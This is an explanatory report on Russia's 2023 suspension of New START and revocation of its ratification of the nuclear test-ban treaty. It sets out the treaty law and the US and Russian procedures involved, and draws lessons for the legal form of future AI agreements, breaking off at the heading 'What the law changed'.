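# Russia's 2023 exits from nuclear arms control and the legal form of AI agreements

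## How states join, suspend and leave treaties

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's forces. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), negotiated in 1996, would ban all nuclear test explosions, but it has never entered into force. In 2023 Russia pulled back from both. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing, according to *Implications of the New START Suspension*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA. Later that year Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT, which the United States had signed but never ratified, as The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (2026) notes. Russia completed each act within weeks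 of a presidential announcement, and commentators cite the two as evidence that ratification does little to stop a rival from leaving an agreement quickly. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), comes close to that view, arguing that a treaty is only as strong as the parties' will to keep it. The claim matters for proposed agreements limiting AI because their drafters have to decide how hard to fight for ratification.

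Russia's two acts in 2023 had little in common legally. It suspended New START, which was in force, and withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had never entered into force.

### From signature to entry into force

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since January 1980. The Convention defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Russia is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, as Lewis (2023) points out in *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech*. The Convention therefore does not apply as a treaty between the two countries, and its rules bind the United States only where they are also customary international law, which states follow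 because they regard it as law. Lewis and IDSA both still used the Convention to explain the New START suspension, and there is no other general code.

Joining a major treaty usually takes four steps, starting with signature. Signing normally shows that a government accepts the text and intends to continue the process of joining, although states may agree that signature alone will bind them. In the United States, the president or the president's representative signs. In Russia, the president decides whether to sign treaties made in the name of the Russian Federation, and the government decides on matters within its own authority.

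Ratification comes next. In the Convention's sense, it is the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound, and it is distinct from the parliamentary vote that comes before it. The US Senate votes on a resolution of ratification but does not itself ratify treaties. The resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present, and a successful vote empowers the president to proceed, according to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's in-house research body. The president then takes the last step by signing an instrument of ratification.

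The federal law *On International Treaties of the Russian Federation* (1995) sets out Russia's procedure. As originally adopted, it requires ratification for treaties that concern disarmament or international arms control, affect the country's defence capability or require changes to federal law. The president submits the treaty to the State Duma, the lower house. If the Duma passes a ratification law, the Federation Council, the upper house, must consider it. The president then signs the law, followed by a separate instrument of ratification, which the foreign minister countersigns.

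The third step is to hand that instrument over. In a two-party treaty, the states exchange instruments. In a treaty with many members, each state deposits its instrument with a depositary, which is a state or an international official that keeps the records and informs the other members. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, consent takes effect only at this point, which may be months after a parliament has voted.

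The fourth step is entry into force, which happens when the treaty's own conditions are met or, if it sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented. New START entered into force in 2011. The CTBT cannot do so until every state on a named list has ratified it, and when Lewis wrote in February 2023 eight had not: the United States, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Under the Convention, a state that has consented to a treaty is a "contracting State" whether or not the treaty is in force, and becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. Lewis called Russia a full party to the CTBT, which is common usage, but in the Convention's terms Russia was a party to New START and only a contracting State to the CTBT.

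States have to perform a treaty only once it is in force. Before that, they have a weaker duty under Article 18 not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has signed subject to ratification has this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has also ratified has it until the treaty enters into force, provided that the wait is not unduly long. Russia's 1995 law repeats the duty. Neither the Convention nor the 1995 law has an article on revoking a ratification before a treaty enters into force, so lawyers have to infer the effect of Russia's revocation from rules written for other situations.

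States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Under the 1995 law, the Duma must receive a treaty that needs a federal law within six months after provisional application begins. According to a text in a United Nations legal series, missing this deadline does not automatically have consequences in international law.

### Leaving a treaty and suspending it

Once a treaty is in force, a state may leave or suspend it only on grounds provided by the treaty or the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state cannot justify failing to carry out a treaty by citing its domestic law, so neither a vote in the Duma nor a US presidential order releases a state from its obligations to the other parties.

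The simplest way to leave a treaty is through its own withdrawal clause (Article 54). A treaty can also end if every party agrees. New START's withdrawal clause, typical of arms control, let either side withdraw if it decided for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to describe those events in a notice, and the treaty would end three months after the other side received it. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. States can also leave treaties of unlimited duration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between Washington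 and Moscow, which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

Suspension is a pause in performance. Under Article 57 it requires either a clause in the treaty or the consent of all the parties, and New START had no such clause. While a valid suspension lasts, the states concerned need not perform the treaty towards each other, but the rest of their legal relationship under it continues, and they must not obstruct a return to performance (Article 72). *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post on the Fordham International Law Journal's blog, observes that the Convention sets no limit on the length or scope of a suspension. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules, had treated suspension as exceptional and temporary.

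A state needs another ground for leaving or suspending a treaty if no clause allows it and the other parties do not consent. One ground is material breach (Article 60), which occurs when a party repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. As a rule, a state must suspend a whole treaty or none of it, and the main exceptions are material breach and clauses that can stand apart from the rest. In a treaty with many parties, a single state may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since one state's rearmament alters the risk for all the others.

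The other ground is a fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62), which the Convention bars states from invoking except in narrow cases. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that an AI treaty might meet the test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But if negotiators had discussed that scenario, they would have foreseen it and would struggle to invoke it. They would do better to write it into a withdrawal clause, and Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances.

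A state that relies on one of these grounds must also follow the procedure in Article 65. It must tell the other parties in writing what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects. If one does, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they have not reached one after twelve months, either side can start a conciliation procedure. An objection can therefore delay the matter for more than a year, whereas New START's withdrawal clause let a state leave in three months even if the other side objected. Whether Russia had a valid ground in 2023, or followed the procedure, is disputed.

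### Three legal forms

A state can make the same promise in different legal forms. The United States can ratify a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or make an executive agreement, which also binds the country internationally but does not need that vote. The president can base an executive agreement on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. Governments also make pledges that are not legally binding.

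| Legal form | Who must approve it | Does it bind? | How the United States can end it | How Russia can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | US: the president, with two-thirds of senators present. Russia: both chambers and the president, by federal law | Yes | The president gives notice, in practice without the Senate | By federal law; in urgent cases the president may suspend first |
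| Executive agreement | US: the president, sometimes on authority from Congress or an earlier treaty. Russia's nearest equivalent: the president or government, but not for arms control | Yes | The president alone, if the agreement rests on presidential power alone | The president or government, whichever approved it |
| Non-binding pledge | The government that makes it | No | Stop honouring it | Stop honouring it |

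These categories are less distinct than a table suggests, as Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) cautions about the American ones. Under the Convention's broad definition, an executive agreement between states is a treaty, and the distinction belongs to US domestic law. The United States makes most of its binding agreements as executive agreements. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* gives State Department figures for 1939 to 1989: 702 treaties that went through the Senate and 11,698 executive agreements. Treaties were thus about 6 percent of the total, consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, which puts them at under 7 percent since the Second World War era. It is unclear whether a president could make a major arms or AI agreement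 this way. The same Congressional Research Service guide reports that the courts have not settled whether some kinds of agreement must go to the Senate, partly because judges have dismissed the challenges without deciding them.

Russian presidents have less discretion. Under the 1995 law, binding agreements that concern arms control or affect defence capability must go through parliament. An AI agreement with military content would probably fall under that rule, so the two countries might need different domestic procedures for the same text.

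Non-binding pledges avoid these procedures, and governments value them for it. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, the United States praised their flexibility and simple procedures. To help Congress keep track of them, a 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send it the texts of significant non-binding instruments, as it does with executive agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The requirement does not cover instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so Congress might never receive a military pledge about AI.

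### Who decides to leave

The US Constitution sets out how the president and Senate make treaties but not how the country leaves them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how the practice has changed. In 1798 Congress declared four treaties with France no longer binding. Through the nineteenth century Congress and the president mostly shared the decision to leave a treaty. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own, and over the twentieth century it became the norm for presidents to act alone.

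Defenders of a president's power to withdraw from treaties alone compare it with the power to dismiss officials whom the Senate had to confirm. Critics answer that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, the supreme law of the land, and that undoing one should take the same consent as making it. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices called the dispute a political question. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress had taken no formal action against the president.

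Congress has since taken such action. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies treaty on observation flights. President Donald Trump gave the other parties notice in 2020 without meeting that requirement, and the Justice Department argued that Congress had no power to impose it. In 2023 Congress went further and barred the president from leaving NATO's founding treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The 2023 law applies only to that treaty, and no court has tested it.

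For other treaties, the mainstream legal view, as Just Security summarises it, is that the president may withdraw if international law allows it and Congress has not forbidden it. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave more than 60 agreements and organisations, as Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) reports. One was the UN climate convention, which requires a year's notice. The Senate had approved the convention, but that vote gave it no part in the decision to leave. Lawfare also reports that the United States joined the Paris Agreement, a sole executive agreement, under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump.

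Under Russia's 1995 law, the body that consented to a treaty is the one that ends or suspends it, which is the principle the critics want for the United States. If consent took the form of a federal law, ending or suspending the treaty also requires a federal law, which the Duma votes on, the Federation Council considers and the president signs. The proposal must include reasons and an estimate of the consequences. In urgent cases, however, the president may suspend a treaty immediately, but must inform both chambers without delay and send the Duma a bill. If the Duma rejects the bill, Russia must resume performance of the treaty at once.

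On paper, a Russian president has less freedom than an American president to end a ratified treaty. This limit depends on the Duma being willing to vote no, and in 2023 the Duma approved both measures.

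## How Russia suspended New START

Both chambers of the Russian parliament approved the suspension of New START on 22 February 2023, the day after Putin's speech, and Putin signed the law on 28 February. By then American inspectors had not visited a Russian nuclear base for almost three years, and Russia had been refusing to admit them for the last six months. The law's effect depends on which parts of the treaty were still working when it passed.

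### What the treaty required

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The sixteen-article treaty, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), set three central limits. Each side had seven years to reduce its arsenal to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each country chose its own mix of weapons within those limits. Both met the limits by February 2018.

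The warhead limit was the hardest to check. Each bomber counted as one warhead whatever its load, but missiles were counted by the number of warheads mounted on them. Parsie (2024) points out in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* that satellites and other national technical means are good at finding silos, submarines and bombers but less capable of monitoring warheads.

The treaty therefore relied on declarations and spot checks, which the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes. Every March and September, each side gave the other its warhead totals and a breakdown by base. Between these updates, it notified the other when weapons moved or changed status, so a missile going into storage would show up as a small fall in deployed warheads. Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed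 missiles or bombers. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. Because the inspectors chose the missile, a false declaration always risked exposure, even though the sample was small. The remaining inspections covered stored, converted and eliminated weapons.

The two countries also exchanged flight-test data, known as telemetry, from an agreed number of missile launches, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing body of officials from both governments, had to meet at least twice a year to deal with compliance questions. By 1 February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, and the commission had met 19 times, according to *The United States Accuses Russia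 of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Society of International Law's journal. All 328 inspections took place before the pandemic, in a little over nine years, so both sides were using nearly their whole quota.

New START was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments agreed on the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. A state that wanted to leave sooner had to give three months' notice under Article XIV, and no article provided for suspension.

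### How verification broke down

The United States and Russia jointly halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Talks on restarting them began in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The talks continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, even though the Biden administration paused the two countries' broader dialogue on nuclear stability. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause in inspections, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to conduct one. Russia responded by exempting every site that was open to inspection. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) dates the exemption to the same day.

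Russia relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol. *Temporary Measures*, from the Russian defence news site DFNC, quotes the clause, which allows a host to temporarily exempt "appropriate facilities" from inspection "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". Moscow said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, so only the Americans could inspect. The United States replied that the clause was meant for specific conditions at specific sites, and that Russia had named none.

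The State Department also disputed the facts in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), maintaining that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that their aircraft had workable routes and that they could also fly commercially. In an earlier report quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, it concluded that Russia's real grievance was the measures other countries had imposed on it over the invasion. The wording of the clause favors the American reading. If a host could exempt all its sites at once for as long as a political quarrel lasted, the other side's right to inspect would depend entirely on the host's goodwill.

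The commission stopped working next. The two sides were due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022, for the first time in a year, with inspections on the agenda. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Russia called off the session a day before, while the American Society of International Law's note says four days before. The Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman blamed the state of relations with Washington. The protocol gave the two sides 45 days from the proposed date to hold a session. Russia let that deadline pass, then refused to set a new date.

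The two sides nevertheless continued to exchange data. The Arms Control Association counted 24,296 notifications up to 18 August 2022, so they must have sent more than 1,100 others by the following February, while Russia was refusing inspections. Russia also made its regular declaration of forces for 1 September 2022. It reported 540 deployed delivery vehicles, 759 launchers and bombers, and 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections, the United States could not check the warhead count at Russian bases.

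The United States first accused Russia of violating New START on 31 January 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). The State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the commission session in time. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) rejected both findings on 8 February and reaffirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the treaty, which Putin suspended thirteen days later.

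So inspections and commission meetings had ended before Russia took any legal step to leave. The suspension then ended the data updates and notifications. Although the legal steps were very quick, 204 days passed between the blanket exemption of August 2022 and the signing of the suspension law. Throughout those months Russia, which had ratified the treaty, professed loyalty to it but refused to carry out an important part of it. This supports the view that ratification did little to hold Russia to its promises, but it is weaker evidence that Russia could leave without warning.

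### From speech to law in seven days

Putin announced the suspension on 21 February in his annual address to parliament. IDSA noted at the time that he did not specify which provisions he meant to suspend. The Biden administration had thought that he might announce a full withdrawal. The Foreign Ministry then pledged, in *Russia Suspends START Treaty*, that Russia would observe the numerical limits for the life of the treaty and keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

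Russia seems to have suspended the treaty through the ordinary procedure in its 1995 law on treaties, carried out very quickly, rather than through the president's emergency power. On 28 February, the day the suspension law took effect, Russia notified the United States and stopped sending treaty notifications. According to *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* (Bugos, 2023), the law also let the president alone decide whether Russia would return. Putin could therefore resume the treaty without another vote in parliament, which had needed to approve the suspension.

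Joining New START had taken 303 days, from the signing in Prague to entry into force on 5 February 2011, compared with seven days between Putin's speech and his signature on the suspension law. Most of the delay was in Washington. The US Senate held more than 20 hearings and approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, 258 days after the signing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Both Russian chambers approved it about a month later.

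The length of the American process is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was for Russia to leave. Joining also required two governments and their legislatures to agree on the same text, while either government could leave on its own. Even a lawful withdrawal would have taken only three months, less than a third of the time it took to bring the treaty into force.

### Why Russia did not withdraw

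If Russia had given notice of withdrawal on the day of the speech, New START would have ended three months later, in late May 2023. By calling its decision a suspension, Russia stopped performing at once, without waiting out the notice period. Saving three months was probably not the purpose, though, because Russia promised to stay within the central limits and so was not claiming the freedom to build up its forces right away.

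A better explanation is that Russia wanted something in return for returning to the treaty. In *Why Russia Is Treating Arms Control Treaties as Bargaining Chips*, Ryan (2024) explains that withdrawal would have permanently freed both countries from its limits, and any later limits would have needed a new agreement. A suspension could end without one, and in the meantime the United States was still under some legal restriction on its arsenal. Ryan argues that this made a Russian offer to return more credible, and that Moscow hoped to trade its return for a cut in Western aid to Ukraine. Parsie interprets the move similarly.

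The public record fits this reading, although it cannot prove what Putin intended. The Foreign Ministry said on 21 February that Russia could reverse the decision if Washington showed "political will" and worked towards general de-escalation. It also asked the United States not to do anything that might obstruct the treaty's resumption, a request close to the wording of Article 72 of the Vienna Convention. If Russia was offering a bargain, the United States did not accept it. The State Department answered that the suspension would not stop American support for Ukraine.

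Russia had suspended an arms control treaty before. In 2007 it suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons. That treaty also had a withdrawal clause for extraordinary events, as Opinio Juris' *Russia "Suspends" Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007) pointed out when Putin announced the suspension. Then too, Russia listed demands and said that its president could reverse the suspension within a short time. It kept taking part in the treaty's consultative group until 2015, when it stopped without having resumed performance of the treaty. The United States never recognised the suspension, and Lewis observes that this did not materially change what Russia did. By 2023, Washington therefore had good reason to discount an assurance that a suspension was temporary.

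Suspension also made Russia look less like the side destroying the treaty. China, for example, avoided criticising Russia and said it hoped Russia and the United States would settle their differences over compliance. It is unclear whether China would have responded more harshly to a withdrawal.

### Whether the suspension was lawful

The United States had not consented to the suspension, so Russia needed a ground in the general law of treaties. Its Foreign Ministry claimed the two main grounds, material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances. Both arguments involved the war in Ukraine.

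Russia's most substantial accusation of breach concerned weapons that the United States had converted so that they no longer counted under the treaty. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) lists 56 launchers for submarine-based Trident missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. Russia had complained for years that it could not reliably confirm the conversions. Its Foreign Ministry put the total at more than 100, apparently because it included some weapons that the United States had reclassified under other names.

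In March 2023 the United States had 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. Another 97 would have put it about 12 percent over a central limit, and a violation of that size could well be a material breach under Article 60 of the Convention. The State Department replied that the converted weapons could no longer deliver nuclear warheads and that it had shown Russia the procedures and the results, as the treaty required. It had also agreed to extra voluntary measures on the submarine launchers, which Russia had publicly acknowledged. Russian inspectors could have examined the converted weapons themselves.

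Russia's conduct weakens the accusation, whether or not the conversions were adequate. The United States converted these weapons to meet limits that took effect in February 2018, and Russia then agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. *Sealing Pandora's Box* (Johnson 2025) quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry praising the extension for "strictly maintaining a balance of interests". Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot suspend a treaty over a breach if it knew of the breach and still agreed that the treaty continues in operation. Russia had also called off the Cairo session of the body that handled such complaints, although the State Department says that every topic Russia had raised was on the agenda.

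Russia's complaint about missile defence is harder to fit into Article 60. The treaty barred both sides from converting missile launchers to hold interceptors, or interceptor launchers to hold missiles, but did not cap their defences. Its preamble recognises a connection between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia declared when it signed and ratified New START that the treaty could work only if American defences did not grow. But the preamble states that the defences of 2010 did not undermine either side's offensive forces, and it contains no promise to keep them at that level. Neither the preamble nor Russia's unilateral declaration created an obligation that the United States could have breached.

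The Foreign Ministry also based its argument about changed circumstances on the preamble, which speaks of mutual trust, cooperation and indivisible security. It argued that Russia would not have signed without those principles and that the United States had abandoned them by openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. Relations had certainly changed, but Article 62 requires more than that. In a passage that Parsie cites, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated New START for the United States, argue that American aid to Ukraine neither affected the basis of the treaty's obligations nor transformed their extent. In 2023 Russia still had to stay under the same ceilings, send the same kinds of data and admit the same number of inspectors as before the war.

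Ryan adds that Russia cannot rely on the change in circumstances because it caused that change by invading Ukraine, in violation of the United Nations Charter's prohibition on the use of force. Every UN member owes that obligation to the others, so Russia owed it to the United States. Russia would deny breaching the Charter, but if it did breach the Charter, this objection alone defeats the argument from changed circumstances.

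The war gave Russia one complaint with more practical weight. Ukraine had attacked bases that held weapons covered by the treaty, and Russia said that the United States had helped with technology and intelligence. Russia's Foreign Ministry called the demand for access to those bases "utterly cynical". Many governments would hesitate to admit inspectors from a country that was arming their enemy. The State Department answered that New START gave hosts the means to keep inspected sites safe. Even if that was too optimistic, attacks on a few bases would have justified only temporarily exempting those bases under the protocol, not exempting all the others or withholding data about them.

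Russia also appears to have skipped the three-month wait in Article 65 of the Convention, since it stopped carrying out the treaty on the day it gave notice. Under the same article, the two sides should have sought a settlement after the United States objected in a diplomatic note of 14 March. Russia could argue that this procedure did not apply to its dealings with the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. But Russian officials had based the suspension partly on the Convention's Article 62.

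The legal critics quoted here are American, and two of them helped to write the treaty. Their conclusion still seems right, because the main weaknesses in Russia's case are visible in the treaty, the Convention and Russia's own statements. But their conclusion had no practical effect on Moscow, and New START gave no court the power to rule on the dispute. The Washington Times (2023) reports that when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was asked in March about the American claim that the suspension was invalid, he repeated that Russia had acted on the president's decision.

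Withdrawing under the treaty's Article XIV would have raised almost none of these difficulties. The article let each party judge for itself which "extraordinary events" justified withdrawal, and attacks on strategic bases would have been an obvious candidate.

### The American countermeasures

If the suspension was invalid, as the United States maintained, New START still bound both countries, and the United States could not simply stop complying either. It could have withdrawn, or suspended the treaty itself in response to Russia's breaches. Some members of Congress wanted a military response. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, called for planning that included deploying more nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon said repeatedly that it saw no change in the posture of Russia's strategic forces and no reason to change its own.

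The administration chose countermeasures instead. A countermeasure is a state's refusal to perform an international obligation in response to another state's violation. Such a refusal would normally be unlawful, but international law permits it if it is meant to bring the violating state back into compliance and is proportionate and reversible. This allowed the United States to withhold information while insisting that the treaty remained in force.

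In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia promptly rejected. After Russia confirmed that it would not send the data update due on 30 March, the United States withheld its own. On 15 May it nevertheless published its totals of 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed delivery vehicles, and 800 launchers and bombers, a small part of the data it would normally have sent to Moscow.

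The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists three more countermeasures that followed on 1 June. The United States stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its weapons. It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused pending applications and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft. It also announced that it would not provide telemetry. It told Russia about the countermeasures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again. It kept to the treaty's central limits and continued to give notice of missile launches and major exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989.

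| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Joint pause from March 2020; refused to host them from August 2022 | Joint pause from March 2020; ready to host from June 2022; barred Russian inspectors from 1 June 2023 |
| Commission sessions | Called off the November 2022 session and refused later ones | Remained willing to meet |
| Twice-yearly data updates | Sent none after the suspension | Withheld from 30 March 2023, but published totals in May |
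| Notifications on weapons | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |

Officials said these steps were meant to induce Russia to comply again, a purpose that a countermeasure must have to be lawful. They also cited reciprocity. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in June that Russia should not receive benefits from a treaty it refused to abide by.

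The second aim was easier to achieve, since the United States had been sending Russia notifications for three months and receiving none. The measures put little pressure on Russia. It had not announced an inspection visit since 25 February 2020, so the loss of visas took away a right it had not used for more than three years. Losing telemetry mattered even less, because the treaty required an exchange only after the commission had agreed on the number of launches, and Russia refused to meet. Losing the notifications and detailed data did hurt Russian planners, but Russia had accepted that risk when it stopped sending its own.

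According to the Fordham International Law Journal blog, the countermeasures also added to the loss of information that Russia had begun, leaving both sides to rely more on assumptions. They did not bring Russia back into compliance. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department found that Russia was still refusing inspections, commission sessions, data updates and notifications.

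## How Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban

When Russia suspended New START, it stopped carrying out a treaty that had been in force for twelve years. In the autumn of 2023, it revoked its ratification of the CTBT, which had been open for signature for twenty-seven years but had not taken effect.

### What the treaty bans and why it has not taken effect

Article I of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The ban applies in the atmosphere, in space, under water and underground, and includes explosions for peaceful purposes. It has no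 expiry date and sets no minimum size. The United States applies what it calls a "zero yield" standard, which rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, according to *An Assessment of Russia's Withdrawal from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2024), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a military law centre at West Point.

The test ban does not yet bind any state as treaty law. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The CTBTO's *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* defines the 44 as the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and formally took part in the 1996 work of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. The CTBTO is the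 treaty's organisation in Vienna, which for now exists only as a preparatory commission.

The list covers the 44 countries that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. The ban cannot take effect until all of them ratify it, so each government has a veto. By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Only 35 of the 44 had ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia is the ninth, and the only one to have ratified the treaty and then revoked its ratification.

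Russia may have helped make the rule so demanding. According to Lenta.ru, Grigory Berdennikov, who led Russia's delegation in the negotiations, said in September 2026 that the treaty is not in force because of Russia's position on the terms of ratification. A looser rule, such as a minimum number of ratifications, would have brought the treaty into force long ago, even without the holdouts. Russia would then have been a party in 2023, and leaving would have been a different legal act from revoking its ratification.

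### The Senate's rejection and Russia's ratification

President Bill Clinton was the first world leader to sign the CTBT, in 1996. In 1999 the treaty won 48 votes in the Senate, far short of the required two-thirds, and 51 senators voted against it. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify or enforce the ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the Senate could still approve the treaty. Donald Trump's first administration said that it would not seek ratification, while Joe Biden's supported the treaty's entry into force. Under a voluntary moratorium, the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Trump said in 2025 that he intended to resume testing.

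Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, knowing that the US Senate had refused to do so the year before. Its ratification law dates from 27 May, and the United Nations notified other states on 3 July. The Russian Foreign Ministry later said that Russia had expected every state with a considerable nuclear potential to follow its example. The difference in status between the two countries, which Russia called unacceptable in 2023, had therefore existed since Russia ratified.

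### From Putin's remarks to the UN notice

On 5 October 2023, at the Valdai Discussion Club, a foreign policy conference in Sochi, Putin was asked whether Russia would resume nuclear testing. He replied that he was not ready to say whether it needed to, according to Kuramitsu (2023), in *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He complained that the United States had signed the CTBT without ratifying it and suggested that Russia could "mirror" this. He said Russia could in theory revoke its ratification, but that this was a question for State Duma deputies. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) took the remarks as an explicit call to act.

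The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, took up the idea the next day. Espreso's *Russian State Duma revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty* (2023) reports that the Duma instructed its international affairs committee on 9 October to consult the Foreign Ministry, and received a bill prepared on Volodin's behalf on 13 October. Deputies approved the first reading on 17 October by 412 votes to none. They approved the second and third readings the next day, with 415 votes in favour on the third. The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Revoke Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published after the first reading, described the remaining stages as largely a formality. The Federation Council passed the law on 25 October by 156 votes to none, according to The Business Standard's *Russian parliament completes passage of law shifting stance on nuclear test ban*.

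Putin signed the law on 2 November, and it took effect that day. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov wrote to the UN secretary-general, the treaty's depositary, on the same date. The UN notice that forwarded his letter to other states, *Russian Federation* (2023), records the withdrawal of Russia's instrument of ratification as effective on 3 November, 29 days after Putin spoke in Sochi.

The revocation took longer than the New START suspension, which took seven days from speech to signature. Putin had announced the suspension as a decision in February, but in October he only suggested revocation and left it to the Duma to propose the law. This let Russian officials present the revocation as parliament's initiative. Resistance in parliament probably had little to do with the slower pace, since nobody in either chamber voted against the revocation.

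### What the law changed

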